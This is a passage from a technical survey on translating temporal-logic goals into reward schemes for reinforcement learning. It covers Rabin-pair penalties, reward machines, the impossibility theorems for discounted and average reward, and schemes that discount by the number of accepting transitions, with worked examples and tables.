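A policy that maximises the average therefore fails with probability at most 1/e times the lowest possible failure probability. On the ring of twenty states, e is 0.05, so if the settling action succeeds with probability 0.999, the failure probability is at most 0.02. With the original success probability of 0.9, the bound is 2, which is uninformative because a probability cannot exceed 1.

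With discounted reward, even the guarantee for certain success holds only if the discount factor is close enough to 1. Suppose the agent can choose between circling a ring and taking a path with ten bad steps followed by good steps forever. At γ = 0.99, the ring is worth 95.5 and the path 90.4, so the agent circles. At γ = 0.999, the ring is worth about 950 and the path about 990, so the agent takes the path. A path with more bad steps would require a higher discount factor.

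### Bad steps that grow ever rarer

The guarantee also requires the policy to be memoryless. For example, an agent that can choose freely between good and bad at each step might choose bad only at steps 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. This is the powers-of-two policy from the previous section with good and bad swapped. After t steps it has made at most 1 + log₂ t bad choices, so its average reward tends to 1, the maximum. But it fails the eventual stability objective in every run because it never stops returning to bad.

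A penalty cannot rule out this policy, because the total penalty after t steps is at most R(1 + log₂ t), so the average penalty per step tends to zero. Even with R = 1,000, the policy's average reward over the first million steps is about 0.98, and it keeps rising towards 1.

Kazemi, Perez and colleagues (2025), in *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives*, give a similar example in which the agent can reset the automaton to its initial state at a price. The agent collects one good step and resets, then collects two and resets, then three, and so on. After t steps it has reset about √(2t) times, so the price per step again fades to nothing. (For the goal itself to fail, the agent also has to leave the good state between these stretches. If it stays there, only the automaton's run fails.)

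In practice this is a smaller worry than the ring, because Q-learning and similar algorithms usually produce memoryless policies on the product.

### Steps that are neither good nor bad

Penalties have more effect when some steps are neutral. In a Rabin pair (B, G), a step can belong to neither set. Suppose a robot should make deliveries (the steps in G) infinitely often and set off an alarm (the steps in B) only finitely often. It gets a reward of 1 for each delivery, −R for each alarm and 0 for any other step.

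Put this robot on a ring where the step back to the start sets off the alarm and every other step is a delivery. Settling leads with probability 0.9 to a place where every step is a delivery. Otherwise the robot breaks down quietly and makes no further deliveries or alarms. The settling policy then averages 0.9 whatever the penalty is. If e is the share of alarms on the ring, the circling policy averages 1 − e − eR, so settling comes out ahead exactly when

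R > 0.1/e − 1.

| States on the ring | Share of alarms (e) | Penalty needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | any above 0 |
| 20 | 0.05 | above 1 |
| 100 | 0.01 | above 9 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | above 99 |
| 10,000 | 0.0001 | above 999 |

The rarer the alarms, the larger the penalty has to be, and a longer ring defeats any fixed value.

An enormous penalty is not always safe, because in some environments it stops the robot from trying to settle. Suppose there is no ring, the robot can either settle or wait forever in silence, and a failed attempt to settle now jams the alarm on. Settling averages 0.9 − 0.1R, where R is the penalty, and waiting averages 0, so at any penalty above 9 the robot waits and never delivers anything. The ring of 1,000 states requires a penalty above 99 and this environment requires one below 9, so no single penalty works in every environment.

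### The first general scheme

In *A Learning Based Approach to Control Synthesis of Markov Decision Processes*, Sadigh, Kim and colleagues (2014) build a general method on rewards of this kind. They give each Rabin pair its own reward function, and the agent learns a separate policy for each pair by maximising discounted reward. They then check the recurrent classes to find which of these policies, if any, meets the goal with probability 1.

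Their theorem, stated in the previous section, is that if success with probability 1 is possible, the method achieves it for at least one pair when the discount factor and penalty are large enough. Intuitively, a high discount factor makes the agent keep returning to G, and a large penalty makes it stop visiting B.

With a reward of 1 and a discount factor close to 1, the penalty in their proof has to exceed 1/p, where p is a lower bound on how often a failing policy returns to a bad state. The table shows the same dependence on rare bad steps. Kazemi and colleagues prove a similar threshold for their resets in MDPs where the agent can get from any state to any other. Their reset penalty must exceed 1 divided by a lower bound on the frequency of resets, taken over the memoryless policies that never stop resetting. In that setting no failure in the environment is permanent, so a large penalty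 does not keep the agent from pursuing a goal it could achieve. But the designer still has to know the bound. *Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* criticizes earlier translations in general for this problem, because their proofs establish that some value of a parameter works without specifying how to compute it.

Sadigh and colleagues tested the method on two problems. In a five-by-five grid, the agent had to visit regions A and B infinitely often and avoid region C. It learned a successful policy with a reward of 500, a penalty of 500 and a discount factor of 0.98. The other problem was a pair of traffic signals, and its goal included the eventual stability requirement that the queues on two roads stay at or below 30 vehicles from some moment on. They report that the learned controller often satisfied the goal in simulation. But simulation is weak evidence of eventual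 stability, because a controller that broke the limit very rarely could produce the same traces.

The grid world with the blue cell showed that the theorem is false. The theorem's proof has two gaps, the first of which concerns what happens after a failure. The proof relies on the claim that, from a state where a reward-maximising policy has already failed, the successful policy would earn more. But the successful policy may succeed only because it never visits that state. In that grid world, no policy can earn anything after visiting the blue cell, so the successful policy would earn no more from there than the failing one.

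The second gap is that the proof swaps the order of "for every" and "there is". By definition, a policy meets the goal with probability 1 if almost every run satisfies some Rabin pair. The proof replaces this with a stronger condition, that a single pair works for all the recurrent classes. The stronger condition doesn't follow from the definition, because different runs can satisfy different pairs, but Sadigh and colleagues write that it readily follows and omit the proof.

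They also left open the conjecture that, with suitable rewards, the method maximises the satisfaction probability even when no policy can satisfy the specification with probability 1. The ring of twenty states is a counterexample. Its Rabin automaton needs only one pair, every state belongs to G or B, and the circling policy scores higher for every choice of reward, penalty and discount factor.

### Two ways to succeed

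Hahn and colleagues exploit the second gap in their Example 1, a grid of four cells. The goal is

((FG g₀) ∨ (FG g₁)) ∧ G ¬blue,

which means settling on g₀ or settling on g₁, and never entering a blue cell. The agent starts in an unlabelled cell. The other cell in its row has the label g₀, the other cell in its column has the label g₁, and the opposite corner is blue. The action *rest* keeps the agent where it is. The action *go* moves it along its row with probability p and along its column with probability 1 − p.

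The agent can meet the goal with probability 1 by going once and then resting wherever it lands. The automaton has one Rabin pair for g₀ and another for g₁. With a reward of 1 and a penalty of R, the two pairs assign rewards as follows.

| Where the agent is | Reward from the g₀ pair | Reward from the g₁ pair |
|---|---|---|
| start | −R | −R |
| g₀ cell | 1 | −R |
| g₁ cell | −R | 1 |
| anywhere after entering blue | 0 | 0 |

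Suppose the designer chooses the g₀ pair and the first move takes the agent to the g₁ cell. It could now rest and meet the goal, but resting costs R at every step. So it goes again. With probability 1 − p it returns to the start and gets another try, and with probability p it enters the blue cell and fails for good. Let v be the probability that it ends up resting in the g₀ cell. Then

v = p + (1 − p)(1 − p)v, so v = p / (1 − (1 − p)²) = 1 / (2 − p).

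With the g₁ pair the roles of row and column change places, and the probability w satisfies

w = (1 − p) + p × p × w, so w = (1 − p) / (1 − p²) = 1 / (1 + p).

At p = 1/2 both equal 2/3. The method learns two policies that each fail a third of the time, and the final check rejects both. A designer who treated the learned average reward as the highest satisfaction probability would also conclude that no policy could exceed 2/3.

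Changing R makes no difference. The agent already avoids staying anywhere it would be penalized, so a larger penalty doesn't change its behavior. At R = 0, resting in the g₁ cell earns nothing, and the agent still does better by taking a risk. The designer has to choose a pair before the run begins, but chance decides which pair a successful run will satisfy. The reward then counts success with the other pair as failure. The task is no harder to learn than the risky grid world. With a different reward scheme, Q-learning took about a quarter of a second to find a policy that always succeeds.

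Adding the two reward functions together would fix this example as long as R is below 1, because staying in either labelled cell would then earn 1 − R per step. But in an environment where the agent could move freely between g₀ and g₁, alternating between them forever would also earn 1 − R per step, even though the agent never settles in either.

Changing the reward values cannot fix this. In such an environment, settling on g₀ and settling on g₁ are equally good, so a reward that depends only on where the agent is must be the same in both places. Alternating between them then earns as much as settling on either one, under both average and discounted reward. *An Impossibility Result in Automata-Theoretic Reinforcement Learning* (Hahn, Perez et al., 2022) concludes more generally that rewards based directly on a Rabin automaton, without extra memory, cannot work for all goals, even if the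 designer tunes them to the environment.

They list Büchi and co-Büchi conditions among those that can be translated without extra memory, so eventual stability does not by itself prevent such a translation. This is consistent with the ring of twenty states, where no fixed reward and penalty worked, because these translations can do more than add up fixed amounts. For example, they can end a run at random after certain transitions.

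## No fixed reward scheme works in every environment

Ending a run at random changes the environment as well as the rewards. Suppose instead that the designer leaves the environment alone and only chooses the reward for each step. The schemes tried so far were simple, such as giving 1 for every good step and a fixed penalty for every bad one. *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (Alur, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) proves that for some goals no rule, simple or complex, works in every environment. The proofs require precise definitions of what a rule may depend on and what it has to achieve.

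### Rewards with memory

The simplest reward rules have no memory. *Environment-Independent Task Specifications via GLTL* (Littman, Topcu and colleagues, 2017) gives an example in which this matters. An agent should reach a goal without entering a bad state on the way. Its first action leads through a bad state for one step and then to the goal. Its second action leads to the goal through a harmless state, but with probability p the agent slips into a bad state and stays there forever. The first action always violates the requirement, so the second is better whenever p is below 1.

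Suppose the discount factor is 0.8, the goal gives a reward of 1, and each step in a bad state costs r. The two actions are worth

first: 0.8 − r

second: 0.8 × (1 − p) − 5pr,

where the 5 is 1/(1 − 0.8), the discounted cost of being stuck for ever. At p = 0.1, the second action comes out ahead if r is above 0.16. At p = 0.19, r has to be above 3. From p = 0.2 upwards no penalty works, because a larger r then costs the second action at least as much as the first. To choose r, the designer has to know how slippery the environment is.

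Littman and colleagues fix the example by adding one bit of memory, which records whether the agent has already hit a bad state. The designer can then give a reward of 1 for reaching the goal without hitting a bad state first, and 0 otherwise. The first action is now worth 0 and the second is worth 0.8 × (1 − p), so the second is better for every p below 1.

Reward machines, which Rodrigo Toro Icarte and colleagues introduced in 2018, provide this kind of memory in general. A reward machine is a finite automaton that runs alongside the environment. At each step, it uses its current state and the agent's latest transition (the old state, the action and the new state) to determine a reward and its own next state. A memoryless reward is a machine with only one state. Combining the machine with the MDP gives a product in which the reward depends only on the current step, so ordinary learning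 algorithms apply. In the experiments in *Reward Machines* (2020), agents that could use the machine's structure needed far fewer samples to learn.

An abstract reward machine reads only labels, such as "at the gate" or "not at the gate". A designer can write one before knowing which states and actions the environment has, and use it unchanged in a yard or a warehouse. An ordinary reward machine can give a different reward for each state and action, but it is defined only for one particular set of states and actions.

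Alur and colleagues define an optimality-preserving translation as a computable rule that turns a goal into a reward specification. The rule may use the states, actions, starting state and labels, but not the transition probabilities, which the designer of a learning agent does not know. Whatever those probabilities are, every policy that maximises the reward must also maximise the probability of meeting the goal.

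This requirement lets the reward rank the other policies in any order, but a single scheme has to work for all transition probabilities. If the designer knew these probabilities, they could easily translate the objective to discounted reward, given enough memory, by computing an optimal policy and giving a reward of 1 for each step that follows it.

### Discounted reward and slow success

Alur and colleagues prove in their first theorem that no discounted scheme captures reachability. Their proof uses an environment in which the agent makes a single choice, at the start.

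- *Gamble* leads to the goal with probability p and otherwise to a dead end.
- *Wait* leads to a waiting room. At each later step, a door opens with probability q and the agent moves to the goal. Otherwise it stays in the room.

Once the agent enters the goal or the dead end, it stays there. An agent that keeps waiting never reaches the goal if q is 0, but reaches it with probability 1 for any q above 0, because the chance that the door stays shut n times in a row is (1 − q)ⁿ, which tends to zero as n grows.

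Suppose some discounted scheme gave the right answer for every p and q. We can rescale its rewards to lie between 0 and 1 without changing the ranking of policies. When p = 1 and q = 0, gambling always succeeds and waiting always fails, so a successful gamble must earn more than waiting forever, by some amount ε.

Now suppose q is positive but tiny. The rewards after the first t steps add up to at most γᵗ/(1 − γ), which is negligible for large t. If q is small enough, the door almost certainly stays shut for those t steps, and until it opens the run is identical to one that waits for ever. The expected reward of waiting is therefore less than ε/2 above that of waiting for ever. If p is just below 1, the expected reward of gambling falls by less than ε/2. Gambling still earns more than waiting, so the scheme wrongly favours it, even though gambling reaches the goal with probability p and waiting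 reaches it with probability 1.

This argument assumes no limit on the scheme's memory, so the theorem also covers rewards that depend on the entire history. A similar argument works for safety. An action that leads to slow but certain failure earns almost as much as one that stays safe forever. It therefore earns more than an action that nearly always fails at once, even though only the latter has any chance of staying safe forever.

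The same environment also rules out discounted schemes for the two long-run goals. An agent that reaches the goal state stays there, so F goal, GF goal and FG goal hold on exactly the same runs.

To see how much harm discounting does, take the simplest scheme, a reward of 1 on first reaching the goal and nothing else. If the agent arrives at step n, the reward has weight γⁿ⁻¹. A policy's value is then its probability of success multiplied by the average weight over its successful runs, so slow success counts for less than quick success. Gambling is worth p, and waiting is worth

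γq / (1 − γ(1 − q)).

| Average wait for the door (1/q) | Value of waiting at γ = 0.99 | Value of waiting at γ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 steps | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| 100 steps | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| 1,000 steps | 0.09 | 0.50 |
| 10,000 steps | 0.01 | 0.09 |

Each value is also the threshold for p above which gambling earns more. With γ = 0.99 and an average wait of 1,000 steps, the agent gives up certain success for a 10% chance of success.

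For any fixed policy, this value approaches the probability of reaching the goal as γ approaches 1, as *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) proves. A designer might therefore hope to solve the problem with a very high discount factor. For waiting to earn more than gambling, however, γ has to satisfy

γ / (1 − γ) > (1/q) × p / (1 − p).

If the gamble succeeds with probability 0.9, the left-hand side must exceed 9 times the average wait. If it succeeds with probability 0.99, the left-hand side must exceed 99 times the average wait. Each environment has a discount factor that is high enough, but no single discount factor is high enough for all environments. Kazemi and colleagues point out that the critical discount factor depends on dynamics the designer does not know. They add that most algorithms for learning discounted values become less stable as the discount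 factor approaches 1.

*On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams et al., 2023) compares 17 ways of specifying an objective, using the stricter standard that the whole ranking of policies has to match. It traces a related limit of discounted reward to continuity. A small change to a policy can change its discounted reward only slightly, with or without a reward machine, but it can make the probability of meeting an LTL goal jump. For example, if the agent had to open the door itself, a policy that never tries would have no chance of success, while one that tries with probability 0.0001 at each step would succeed with probability 1. Average reward can jump in the same way.

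### Average reward for reachability and safety

A finite delay does not change average reward, and Alur and colleagues use this in their second theorem to translate both reachability and safety. For reachability, a two-state abstract machine is enough. It starts in a state where every step earns 0. When it reads the goal's label, it moves permanently to the other state, where every step earns 1. A run that reaches the goal averages 1, however late it arrives, and a run that never reaches it averages 0. A policy's average reward therefore equals its probability of reaching the goal. In the environment with the door, waiting averages 1 and gambling averages p.

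For safety, the machine gives a reward of 1 at every step until it reads a bad label, and 0 from then on. In both cases, the average reward equals the satisfaction probability for every policy, so the translation preserves the full ranking of policies.

Undiscounted total reward also works for reachability, as *Parameter-Independent Strategies for pMDPs via POMDPs* (2018) notes. If the agent gets a reward of 1 when it first reaches the goal and no other reward, the expected total is the probability of reaching the goal.

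These translations rely on a single event that permanently decides whether the goal holds, such as the first arrival or the first violation, so the machine only has to record that event. Repeated reachability has no such event, because no finite part of a run decides whether the goal holds.

### Average reward and ever rarer success

A memoryless reward of 1 for each good event fails on the ring from the standard example. If the risky policy succeeds with probability p, it earns a higher average reward once the ring has more than 1/p states. When p is 0.99, two states are enough, even though going around the ring then produces a good event every second step.

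A machine with more states does better because it can count the steps since the last good event and give a reward of 1 at that event and at each of the next nine steps. On the ring of ten states from the standard example, the safe policy then averages 1 and the risky one 0.5, so they are ranked correctly. But on a longer ring of n states the safe policy averages 10/n, which falls below 0.5 once the ring has more than 20 states, and the ranking is wrong again. Extending the reward to a million steps per good event only raises the limit to two million states.

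Alur and colleagues prove in their third theorem that every abstract machine with average reward has such a limit. They assume that a machine works for GF good in every environment and derive a contradiction. We can again assume that the rewards lie between 0 and 1, and discard any machine states that no input can reach. The proof uses cycles of machine states. A cycle is *busy* if the machine reads "good" at every step and *idle* if it reads "not good" at every step.

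1. Every busy cycle must have a higher average reward than every idle cycle. To see why, take an environment with two actions and no chance involved. One action produces labels that lead the machine into the busy cycle and keep it there, and the other does the same for the idle cycle. The first action meets the goal and the second does not, so the first must have the higher average. The machine has only finitely many cycles, so there is a smallest gap between a busy and an idle average. Call it ε.

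2. Every finite machine has a part that it cannot leave once inside, and in which every state can lead to every other. Start there and keep supplying "not good" until a machine state repeats. This produces an idle cycle. Let c be its length, x its average reward and u one of its states.

3. From u, supply "good" once and then any labels that lead back to u. This is a detour of some length d.

4. Build an environment in which one action makes the machine go round the idle cycle m times, take the detour once, and repeat this for ever. A good event occurs in every round, so the action meets GF good with certainty. Only the d steps of the detour can raise the average above x, and each earns at most 1, so the average is at most x + d/(mc + d). Choose m large enough to bring this below x + ε/2.

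5. Let a second action lead to a busy cycle with probability p and otherwise to a dead end with no good events. The busy cycle averages at least x + ε, so this action averages at least p(x + ε). With p close enough to 1, this is more than x + ε/2.

The second action therefore has the higher average, although it fails with probability 1 − p and the first action never fails. This contradicts the assumption that the machine works in every environment.

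For the machine that rewards ten steps per good event, the idle cycle is a single state with average reward 0, and the busy cycle averages 1. The detour takes 11 steps and earns 10, so with m idle steps between detours, the sure action averages 10/(m + 11). If the other action succeeds half the time, its expected average is 1/2, so the sure action has the lower average when m is at least 10.

Alur and colleagues state the theorem for repeated reachability, but the construction also works for eventual stability if the labels are exchanged. One action takes the machine many times round a busy cycle, then makes it read "not good" once and return, and repeats this forever. The resulting run never satisfies FG good, but its average reward can be made as close as we like to the busy cycle's. The other action leads to the same busy cycle with probability p and otherwise to a dead end. Its average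 stays below the busy cycle's by at least (1 − p)ε, so with enough rounds the first action has the higher average. The ring of twenty states in the previous section was a small example of this.

### Rewards chosen for a known set of states

In the third theorem, the designer chooses the machine first, and the environment can then be as large as the proof requires. The theorem does not rule out a machine built for a particular set of states and actions that the designer already knows. Alur and colleagues left open whether such a machine always exists. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* proves that it does, for average reward and every omega-regular goal, using a construction described in a later section.

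The machine in that construction needs memory, because a memoryless reward is not enough even when the states are known. A ring cannot have more steps than the environment has states, but chance can make good events rare even in a small environment. The same paper proves this with an MDP in which the agent again has two options. Action *a* leads with probability p₁ to a state where every step is a good event, and otherwise to permanent failure. Action *b* keeps the agent at the start with probability p₂, and otherwise takes it on a short trip that includes one good event and returns to the start.

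If both probabilities are 1, *a* succeeds and *b* stays at the start forever without a good event. The reward for a step in the good state must therefore be higher than the reward for staying at the start. If both probabilities are slightly below 1, always choosing *b* produces infinitely many good events with probability 1, while *a* succeeds only with probability p₁. But the average rewards barely change, so *a* still earns more. Rewarding a fixed number of steps after each good event would fail here too, because the average time between good events grows without limit as p₂ approaches 1.

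For another goal, memoryless rewards fail even when the designer knows every transition probability. In the earlier car example, the goal is to visit a petrol station exactly once. The environment is deterministic, and the car returns to the road after each visit. Every successful policy visits the station once and then stays on the road for ever, so its average reward equals the reward for a step of staying on the road. A car that never visits the station gets the same average. If the successful policies maximise the average reward, so does never visiting the station, so no memoryless reward works.

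Subramani and colleagues make the more general point that average reward cannot distinguish two policies that behave alike after a finite time. Discounted reward can, but the memoryless scheme still fails, because for any memoryless discounted reward in a finite MDP, some memoryless policy is optimal. In this example, a memoryless policy either never drives to the station or keeps returning to it, and it fails the task either way.

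A reward machine solves the problem under average reward. Like the goal's automaton, it tracks visits, and it gives a reward of 1 per step only while the count is exactly one. A car that visits once and then stays on the road averages 1, and every other run averages 0.

### Which goals have a translation

The environments in the first and third theorems both contain a dead end. Average reward works for more goals when the agent can always get from any state to any other. Kazemi and colleagues prove this for absolute liveness goals, in which a successful run stays successful after any finite beginning is added to it. F good, GF good and FG good qualify, but G good does not, because one bad step at the beginning violates it. Their scheme is the one from the previous section that penalizes the agent for resetting the automaton.

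They also allow states that the agent eventually leaves permanently under every policy, provided that a successful run stays successful when a finite number of steps is removed from its start. GF good and FG good meet this condition, but F good does not, because the removed steps may include the only good one.

Another way around the theorems is to change the goal. Alur, Bastani and colleagues (2023), in *Policy Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning for Discounted LTL*, use a version of LTL that gives less weight to later events. When all the discount factors in the formula are the same, they use a reward machine to translate it into discounted reward. The reward then matches the formula, but the formula, unlike one in standard LTL, values late success less than early success.

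| Goal | Kind of reward | Does a translation exist? |
|---|---|---|
| Reachability, safety, GF good or FG good | Discounted, with any amount of memory | No |
| Reachability | Undiscounted total, with one reward on first arrival | Yes |
| Reachability or safety | Average, with an abstract reward machine | Yes |
| GF good or FG good | Average, with an abstract reward machine | No |
| GF good | Average, memoryless, chosen for known states and actions | No |
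| Exactly one visit | Average, memoryless | No, even if the designer knows the transition probabilities |
| Any omega-regular goal | Average, with a reward machine built for known states and actions | Yes |
| Any absolute liveness goal | Average, with a penalty for resets | Only if every state can lead to every other and the penalty is large enough for the environment |
| Discounted LTL | Discounted, with a reward machine | Yes, if all discount factors in the formula are equal |

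## Rewards that count successes with fading weight

The schemes so far only assign rewards to the environment's steps, but the scheme that Hahn and colleagues proposed in 2018 also changes the environment, at least during training. It starts from the product of the MDP and a limit-deterministic Büchi automaton and adds a final state that the agent can never leave. The designer picks a number ζ (zeta) strictly between 0 and 1. Each time the agent takes an accepting transition, it moves to the final state with probability 1 − ζ and otherwise continues as usual. Every step in the final state earns 1 and every other step earns 0, so a policy's average reward is its probability of ever reaching the final state.

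Each accepting transition has probability 1 − ζ of taking the run to the final state, so a run that keeps making accepting transitions gets there with probability 1, however long the gaps between them. In the standard example, the safe policy makes one accepting transition per lap. The chance that it has not reached the final state after n of them is ζⁿ, which tends to zero, so it scores 1. The risky policy makes an accepting transition at every step if it lands in the bright state and none if it lands in the dark one, so it scores 0.5. These scores hold at every ζ and for a ring of any length. At ζ = 0.99 the safe policy takes 1,000 steps on average to reach the final state, while the risky policy takes 100 when it succeeds, but a finite delay does not change the average reward.

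One formula covers every policy. Let N be the number of accepting transitions that a run would take if nothing ended it. The chance that all N tickets lose is ζᴺ, so

score = E[ 1 − ζᴺ ],

where ζᴺ counts as 0 if N is infinite. A successful run contributes exactly 1, whether its successes come at every step or ever more rarely. The policy that chooses *b* only at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, which has an average reward of zero under the simple scheme, scores 1 here.

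If some policy meets the goal with probability 1, then for every ζ, any policy with the highest score also meets it with probability 1. The highest score is then 1, and a policy can reach it only if N is infinite in almost all of its runs.

### How close to 1 ζ has to be

When no policy succeeds with probability 1, the choice of ζ matters because a run can earn reward before it fails. A run that takes k accepting transitions and then never takes another contributes 1 − ζᵏ instead of 0.

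| ζ | Failure after 10 accepting steps | After 40 | After 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.65 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| 0.99 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| 0.999 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.63 |
| 0.9999 | 0.001 | 0.004 | 0.10 |

Suppose an agent can choose between a corridor with 40 accepting steps followed by a dead end, and a gamble that succeeds with probability 0.3 and otherwise earns nothing. At ζ = 0.99 the corridor scores 0.33, so the agent chooses it even though it is certain to fail. The gamble scores higher only when ζ is above about 0.991.

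Hahn and colleagues prove that in every finite MDP, all values of ζ close enough to 1 give the right answer. Write S for a policy's satisfaction probability. Its score is at least S, because successful runs contribute 1 each. To bound the score from above, note that the chance of winning with at least one of k tickets is at most k times the chance of winning with one, so 1 − ζᵏ ≤ k(1 − ζ). A failing run takes all its accepting transitions before it enters a recurrent class. If f is the expected number of accepting transitions before that point, then

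S ≤ score ≤ S + (1 − ζ) × f.

The highest score is a highest probability of reaching a state, and some deterministic memoryless policy always attains it, so it is enough to compare policies of this kind. There are finitely many. Let f_max be the largest f among them, and let δ be the gap between the highest satisfaction probability and the next highest. If

(1 − ζ) × f_max < δ,

every policy that falls short of the highest satisfaction probability S* scores less than S + δ, which is at most S*. The best policy scores at least S*, so it comes first. In the corridor example f_max is 40 and δ is 0.3, and the condition asks for ζ above 0.9925, slightly more than necessary.

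Both f_max and δ depend on the transition probabilities, which the learning agent does not know. It doesn't help to know the states. Take a state in which every step is accepting but leads to a dead end with probability q. A run that stays there is certain to fail eventually, and its score is

(1 − ζ) / (1 − ζ(1 − q)).

With ζ = 0.99 and q = 0.001 this is 0.91, and it approaches 1 as q approaches 0. For any ζ fixed in advance, a small enough q makes a policy that is certain to fail score higher than one that succeeds 90% of the time. Therefore, no single ζ makes the translation preserve optimality in every environment, although each environment has a ζ that works.

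The automaton for FG good turns eventual stability into a Büchi condition, so it needs no separate treatment. On the ring of twenty states from an earlier section, no fixed reward and penalty could rank the settling policy above the circling one. With fading weights, the settling policy scores 0.9 at every ζ. A circling agent can commit as it leaves the start, take 19 accepting transitions and then reach the bad state, which sends the automaton to its dead state. Its score is 1 − ζ¹⁹, which falls below 0.9 when ζ exceeds about 0.886.

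### Accepting steps that lead nowhere

Hahn and colleagues tested the effect of ζ on a model called *deferred*, which has 41 states and a single choice. Action *a* leads through a chain of accepting transitions to permanent failure, while action *b* leads through a chain of non-accepting transitions to permanent success. For each value of ζ, they ran Q-learning five times, with 20,000 episodes of 80 steps each, and averaged the results.

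Action *b* is certain to succeed, so it should rank first for every ζ. But at low values of ζ, Q-learning rated the two actions equally. The experiment used the software Mungojerrie, which picks at random among the top-rated actions, so the resulting policy met the goal with probability 0.5. As ζ rose, this probability jumped to 1. The learned score of *a* kept falling and reached 0 at ζ = 0.9999.

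The theorem is about exact scores, and the difference between them can be far too small for a learner to detect. With 40 accepting steps before failure and ζ = 0.5, *a* would score about a trillionth less than *b*. A higher ζ makes the difference easier to detect but makes rewards rarer. At ζ = 0.9999, even an agent that takes an accepting transition at all 80 steps reaches the final state in fewer than 1% of episodes, so on average at most about 160 of the 20,000 episodes end in a reward.

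Hahn and colleagues have the agent pick at random among the top-rated actions because always choosing the same one can miss the goal. For example, if a single state has two loops and only one is accepting, both have a score of 1, because an agent that takes the other loop can always switch to the accepting one later. An agent that always breaks the tie in favor of the non-accepting loop never meets the goal, but one that chooses at random takes the accepting loop infinitely often.

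They also ran the scheme on 21 models with between 3 and 122 states, including *deferred*. In each case, a model checker, which computes the answer from full knowledge of the MDP, confirmed the satisfaction probability that Q-learning had found. The highest satisfaction probability is 1 in 19 of the models, so every ζ is correct for them in theory. In the other two, it is 0.5 and 0.823. The results are good evidence that Q-learning can work with this scheme on small problems, but weak evidence about how to choose ζ when no policy is sure to succeed.

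### Paying at each success

With ζ close to 1, an agent may take thousands of accepting transitions before it receives its first reward. In *Faithful and Effective Reward Schemes for Model-Free Reinforcement Learning of Omega-Regular Objectives*, Hahn, Perez and colleagues found two ways to give rewards earlier without changing how policies are ranked.

The first keeps the final state but gives a reward of 1 for every accepting transition, whether or not it ends the run. A run can enter the final state only once, and each accepting transition leads there with probability 1 − ζ. The probability of reaching the final state is therefore 1 − ζ times the expected number of rewards. This means each policy's expected total reward is its old score divided by 1 − ζ. At ζ = 0.99, the expected total in the standard example is 100 for the safe policy and 50 for the risky one. The totals are finite because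 every successful run eventually ends by chance.

The second way does without the final state. The first accepting transition earns 1, the second ζ, the third ζ² and so on, and the steps in between make no difference. To see that this gives the same totals, go back to the version with a final state. There the agent gets to take accepting transition number n + 1 only if none of the first n ended the run, which has probability ζⁿ. A reward of 1 that arrives with probability ζⁿ has the same expected value as a certain reward of ζⁿ. Adding up the certain rewards gives

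E[ 1 + ζ + ζ² + … + ζᴺ⁻¹ ] = E[ 1 − ζᴺ ] / (1 − ζ).

Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2020) state the rule as "discount whenever you have earned a reward" in *Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning with Omega-Regular Objectives*, a short note on the same idea.

This scheme discounts a reward by the number of successes before it, whereas ordinary discounting uses the number of steps. The risky policy loses its advantage because it gains nothing by collecting successes quickly.

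Voloshin and colleagues use the same rule, which they call eventual discounting. Their agent receives a reward of 1 at each visit to an accepting state, and the discount factor γ applies only at those visits. Replacing γ with ζ gives the sum above. In their two-action example, the sure action is now worth 1/(1 − γ) and the risky one α/(1 − γ), so the sure action has the higher value for every α below 1.

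They also bound the loss from a γ that is too low. Let m be the largest expected number of accepting visits on failing runs, over all policies the agent might use. They prove that the policy with the highest value has a satisfaction probability within 2 × ln(1/γ) × m of the best possible. The score formula gives a bound less than half as large. The policy with the highest score scores at least S*, since the best policy does, and its score exceeds its satisfaction probability by at most (1 − γ) × m. The loss is therefore at most (1 − γ) × m. For m = 40 and γ = 0.9999, the bound is 0.004 instead of 0.008.

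Neither bound guarantees anything if m is infinite. In a finite MDP, m is always finite for deterministic memoryless policies, but it can be infinite if randomised policies are allowed. Suppose the agent is in an accepting loop with an exit to a dead end. A policy that takes the exit with probability ε at each step makes about 1/ε accepting visits before it fails, and ε can be arbitrarily small. Voloshin and colleagues write that nobody could tell such policies from optimal ones "until the heat death of the universe". They add that a computer can represent only finitely many policies, which makes m finite again. Even then, m can be far too large for the bounds to be useful.

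### Two discount factors

A year before the two papers on paying at each success, Bozkurt, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Control Synthesis from Linear Temporal Logic Specifications using Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, had proposed a scheme that discounts every step, but by different amounts. At an accepting state the agent earns 1 − β and the discount factor is β. At any other state it earns nothing and the discount factor is γ, which is closer to 1. (They write γ with a subscript B for β.) A run that is in an accepting state at every step earns

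(1 − β)(1 + β + β² + …) = 1.

They prove that every memoryless policy's value approaches its satisfaction probability as both factors approach 1, provided that γ gets there much faster. Precisely, the ratio

r = (1 − γ) / (1 − β)

has to tend to zero. The standard example shows why. If we count accepting steps instead of accepting states, the risky policy is worth 0.5. Each lap of the safe policy has nine ordinary steps and one accepting step, so its value V satisfies

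V = γ⁹ × (1 − β + βV), which gives V = γ⁹(1 − β) / (1 − βγ⁹).

When both factors are close to 1, this is about 1/(1 + 9r).

| γ, with β = 0.99 | r | Safe | Risky |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1 | 0.096 | 0.5 |
| 0.999 | 0.1 | 0.525 | 0.5 |
| 0.9999 | 0.01 | 0.917 | 0.5 |
| 0.99999 | 0.001 | 0.991 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

The first row is ordinary discounting, scaled by 1 − γ, and it ranks the policies in the wrong order. The last row is eventual discounting. In the rows between, each ordinary step discounts later rewards slightly, and on a long enough ring this adds up to reverse the correct ranking. With the values Bozkurt and colleagues used in their experiments, 0.99 and 0.99999, the safe policy stays ahead on rings of up to about 1,000 states.

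Tests of the scheme used a simulated robot that moves in the intended direction with probability 0.8 and slips to each side with probability 0.1. In the first task, the robot had to settle in one of two kinds of safe cell without ever entering an unsafe one. The shortest route had a 0.2 chance of entering an unsafe cell. After 100,000 episodes, the robot had learned a longer route that avoids unsafe cells with probability 1.

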